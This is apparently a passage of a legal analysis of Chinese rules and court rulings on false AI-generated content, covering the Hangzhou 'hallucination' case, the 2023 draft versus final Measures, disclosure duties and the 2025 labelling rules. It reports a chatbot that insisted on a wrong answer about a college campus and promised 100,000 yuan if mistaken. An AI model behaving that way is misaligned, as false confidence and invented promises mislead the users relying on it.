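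The Nanjing remedy also differs from the one Xu Wei had recommended a year earlier. Xu expected damages to be low, as they were, but considered an apology unsuitable for a provider that was merely negligent. Xu preferred that the provider send a correction to the users who had received the false answer, or post one on its website if it could not identify them. A correction would probably have done more for Li's reputation than a letter addressed to him.

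### Users who publish, and errors without liability

A user who copies a false answer into a public post can be liable as well. The Beijing Internet Court (2026), in *AI生成不是免责事由！*, describes an unnamed defendant who had AI write a video script about a livestreamer's death and posted the result unchecked. The script accused the streamer's team of pressing him to work against medical advice. The court held that users must verify such claims before publishing them, and ordered the defendant to apologize and pay some compensation to the agency that had employed the streamer.

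The Guangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result in a case about an article on an investment company, as *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reports in *依法惩治“按键伤企”！*. The user had given the AI system false material and prompted it to expand 1,700 characters into more than 15,000. In both cases the claimant sued the person who published the text, so neither court had to decide the AI provider's share of responsibility. Xu Wei would hold whoever republishes the text responsible for the resulting harm.

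A false answer does not always make the provider liable. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, it stood by its answer and promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a Zhejiang legal newspaper. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

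The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise for itself or for the company. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the remaining issues were whether ordinary fault liability or strict product liability applied and whether the provider had taken enough care. The court applied fault liability and found that the provider had met its duty of care, so the user recovered nothing.

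## How accurate AI output must be and what providers must disclose

The Hangzhou user lost even though nobody disputed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. The court applied a duty of effort, which a provider breaches only if it fails to take adequate steps to make its output reliable. A provider would breach a duty of result whenever its output was false, however careful it had been. The April 2023 draft came close to imposing a duty of result for accuracy, but the Measures replaced it with a duty of effort.

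### The accuracy clauses

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It also required providers to take measures to prevent false information, which it listed as forbidden content alongside subversion, terrorism and pornography.

Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. The article's list of forbidden content includes "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息), which probably does not cover harmless mistakes.

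The clauses on training data changed in the same way. Article 7 of the draft required providers to be able to guarantee that their data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, while Article 7 of the Measures only requires them to take effective measures to improve those qualities. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations.

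The rules on annotation, in which people label training examples, became more detailed. The draft required clear rules, training for annotators and spot checks. The Measures add quality assessments and supervision of the annotators' work. A company can take and document all these steps, whereas it cannot guarantee that every sentence of AI output is true.

The draft's "true and accurate" requirement was less absolute than it sounds. It gave providers three months to prevent a bad answer from recurring, which shows that the regulator expected some bad answers. But the draft made no exception for a provider that had taken every reasonable precaution before the first bad answer appeared.

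### Why critics thought the draft unworkable

A language model generates an answer piece by piece, predicting likely continuations from patterns in its training data. These continuations are often true, but the process does not itself check whether they are. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, describes such models as probabilistic systems with no understanding of accuracy. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places generated answers above search results, drew on an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

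The University of Hong Kong's announcement of a September 2025 study distinguishes answers that conflict with real-world facts from answers that depart from the context the user supplied. Factual errors include distorting known information, such as attributing one person's actions to another, and inventing information the model lacks. The study, *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (Jiang Zhenhui and colleagues, 2025), tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. The models were better at staying within the context than at avoiding factual errors, the kind that matters most under an accuracy clause. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results show that the problem was still substantial two years after the draft.

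Chinese companies and lawyers objected mainly to the guarantee on training data. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report doubts that anyone could ensure the authenticity of data taken from the open internet or generated by other models. Small firms that built services on open-source models had a further difficulty, because developers often release such models without fully disclosing the training data, and other contributors then modify them. A firm using such a model could not describe data it had never seen, and might be unable to retrain the model within three months.

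The output clause also required content to be true regardless of what a user had asked for, even if it was a fairy tale. The Measures refer to the type of service, which makes it possible to treat such requests differently.

Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry, influenced the revision. The companies had an interest in lighter duties, but they were right about feasibility, because developers could reduce the rate of false answers but could not promise to eliminate them.

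The change makes the requirement vague, since the Measures do not define an "effective" measure. *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究* (2024), a study of AI and false information, argues that the Measures also leave supervision and legal liability for false information unclear. Technical standards may fill part of the gap. According to Sun and Zeng, China's committee for information security standards listed 48 planned standards between May and July 2023, three of them specifically on generative AI.

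### A wrong answer about a college

The Hangzhou dispute, which concerned a campus of a vocational college in Yunnan province, shows how the two standards differ. Under the draft, the chatbot's untrue answer would have breached the accuracy clause and might also have counted as forbidden false information. The provider's precautions would not have affected whether there was a breach, though a regulator might have considered them when choosing a penalty. The three-month deadline would also have applied once the user reported the error.

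Under the Measures, a regulator would have to examine how the provider tried to make its answers reliable. It might ask whether the system consulted current admissions pages and whether the company tested answers to common questions. The duty in Article 14 to remove content and correct the model would probably not apply, because a mistaken description of a campus is not in itself unlawful. A provider that knew about such a mistake might therefore have no duty under that article to correct it. But if the model kept repeating the mistake after a complaint, the provider would find it harder to argue that its measures were effective.

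### How the Hangzhou court assessed the provider

The user sued on 25 July 2025. CTILS dates the judgment to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports it as the first Chinese ruling that a developer was not liable for an AI hallucination. Neither side appealed.

浙江法治报 gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning. The court rejected strict product liability partly because a general chatbot has no specific, fixed use and no workable test of quality. It also found that the provider could not sufficiently foresee or control the output, that information is not usually highly dangerous, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. The first two points closely resemble the feasibility objection to the draft. The point about danger is weaker for a service that gives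 medical advice, although the court limited it to ordinary circumstances.

The type of loss also mattered. The user said that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and forced him to spend money on checking facts and pursuing his claim. This was purely economic loss, not an injury to his property or to a personal right such as reputation, so the court could not infer wrongdoing from the loss itself and had to ask whether the provider had breached a duty of care. This helps explain why he lost while the Nanjing lawyer won his case over a false conviction. The lawyer's claim concerned his reputation, which the Civil Code protects as a right.

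The court divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

- It must strictly review output for toxic, harmful or illegal information that the law prohibits.
- It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be inaccurate, with a direct and immediate warning in particular situations where major interests are at stake.
- It must use technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate.

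The provider had warned users on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found these precautions sufficient. Retrieval can fail, as the Google example about bees shows, but a duty of effort does not require a method that always works.

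The finding on warnings is more open to doubt. Choosing a college arguably puts major interests at stake, but the newspaper did not report whether the court thought so. A standing notice that answers may be wrong is also a weak safeguard when the chatbot rejects a correction and offers 100,000 yuan if it is mistaken. The court thought that a user could not reasonably rely on this randomly generated promise. That justifies rejecting the claim to the money, but it doesn't show that the general notice was enough to make a user doubt the information about the campus.

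A standard based on industry practice would let a poor safeguard pass if every company used poor ones. The court responds that the duty of care changes with the technology, so a precaution that was sufficient in 2025 may not be sufficient later.

In a comment printed with the newspaper's report, Cheng describes accuracy as a duty of means and avoiding prohibited content as a duty of result. Under the second duty, a provider would be at fault as soon as its system generated illegal information. A civil court would then be applying a content-review duty that comes largely from public law, which is close to what worried Yao in 2018. The point did not decide the Hangzhou case, because the information about the campus was wrong but not prohibited. It could decide a later case about defamation or incitement.

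The draft's accuracy clause might have changed the finding on fault. If a court had treated a breach of that clause as negligence, the false answer alone could have established fault. The user would probably still have lost, because he produced no evidence of actual harm and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

### Disclosure to users and to regulators

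Yao and Li's article lists information disclosure among its keywords, but the record does not show what they wanted providers to disclose, to whom, or which risk this would reduce. Yao also has no documented opinion on the accuracy clauses.

Tan Zuocai (2023), in *ChatGPT的法律风险与治理路径*, argues that disclosure should vary with the user's expertise, to keep ChatGPT from excessively blurring the boundary of trust between people and machines. Under this approach, a school-leaver asking about colleges might need a plainer warning than an admissions officer using the same system.

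Article 17 of the draft took a different approach. It covered information that could affect users' trust or choices, including:

- the sources, scale, type and quality of training data
- the rules for human annotation, and the scale and type of the annotated data
- the basic algorithms and technical systems

Providers had to supply this information as the authorities required, but the article did not specify whether users would receive it or only officials. Most users could have done little with it. A description of the training data would not tell an applicant whether a particular campus existed, though it might help an expert notice that the data contained little about vocational colleges.

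Article 19 of the Measures makes clear that providers must disclose information to the authorities. When the authorities inspect a service, the provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors necessary technical and data support. The article no longer refers to users' trust or expressly requires providers to describe the quality of the data. Officials who learn trade secrets or personal information during an inspection must keep them confidential.

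Sun and Zeng consider Article 19 narrower than the draft but also stricter, because they think it requires providers to hand over their training data and algorithms rather than describe them. This reading goes somewhat beyond the article's wording, which requires explanations and "necessary" support. An inspector could still ask for samples of the data, and a provider would find it hard to refuse if the inspection depended on them.

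Disclosure to an inspector can reveal poor data or careless annotation before they cause more errors, but it does not tell users how far to trust an answer. The Measures address this through the general transparency requirement in Article 4 and through Article 10, which requires providers to publish the intended users, occasions and purposes of their services and to guide people in using them. The Hangzhou ruling makes this more concrete by treating a conspicuous warning as part of the duty of care.

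Warnings protect providers as well as users, as Xu Wei notes for claims about reputation. Ivy Liang advises companies to keep dated versions of their warnings and terms of service as evidence for future lawsuits. Since a warning may reduce a company's liability without making its answers more accurate, there is good reason to use warnings in addition to technical safeguards, not instead of them.

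### The labelling rules of 2025

China has since made its disclosure rules on labelling much more specific. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. They require visible or audible labels on many kinds of generated content, and hidden labels in file metadata that record that the content is artificial and identify the service provider. Platforms that distribute content must check for these hidden labels and tell the public when they find one.

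These rules deal with where content came from, not whether it is true. A label would have added little for the Hangzhou user, who already knew he was talking to a chatbot. It is more useful to someone who later sees the answer on social media and might otherwise assume a person had researched it. But the label does not show which statements are unreliable, and a user who copies only the words of an answer can omit both labels. The rules also do not require providers to tell the public about their training data, so they require only a small part of the disclosure that Article 17 of the draft described.
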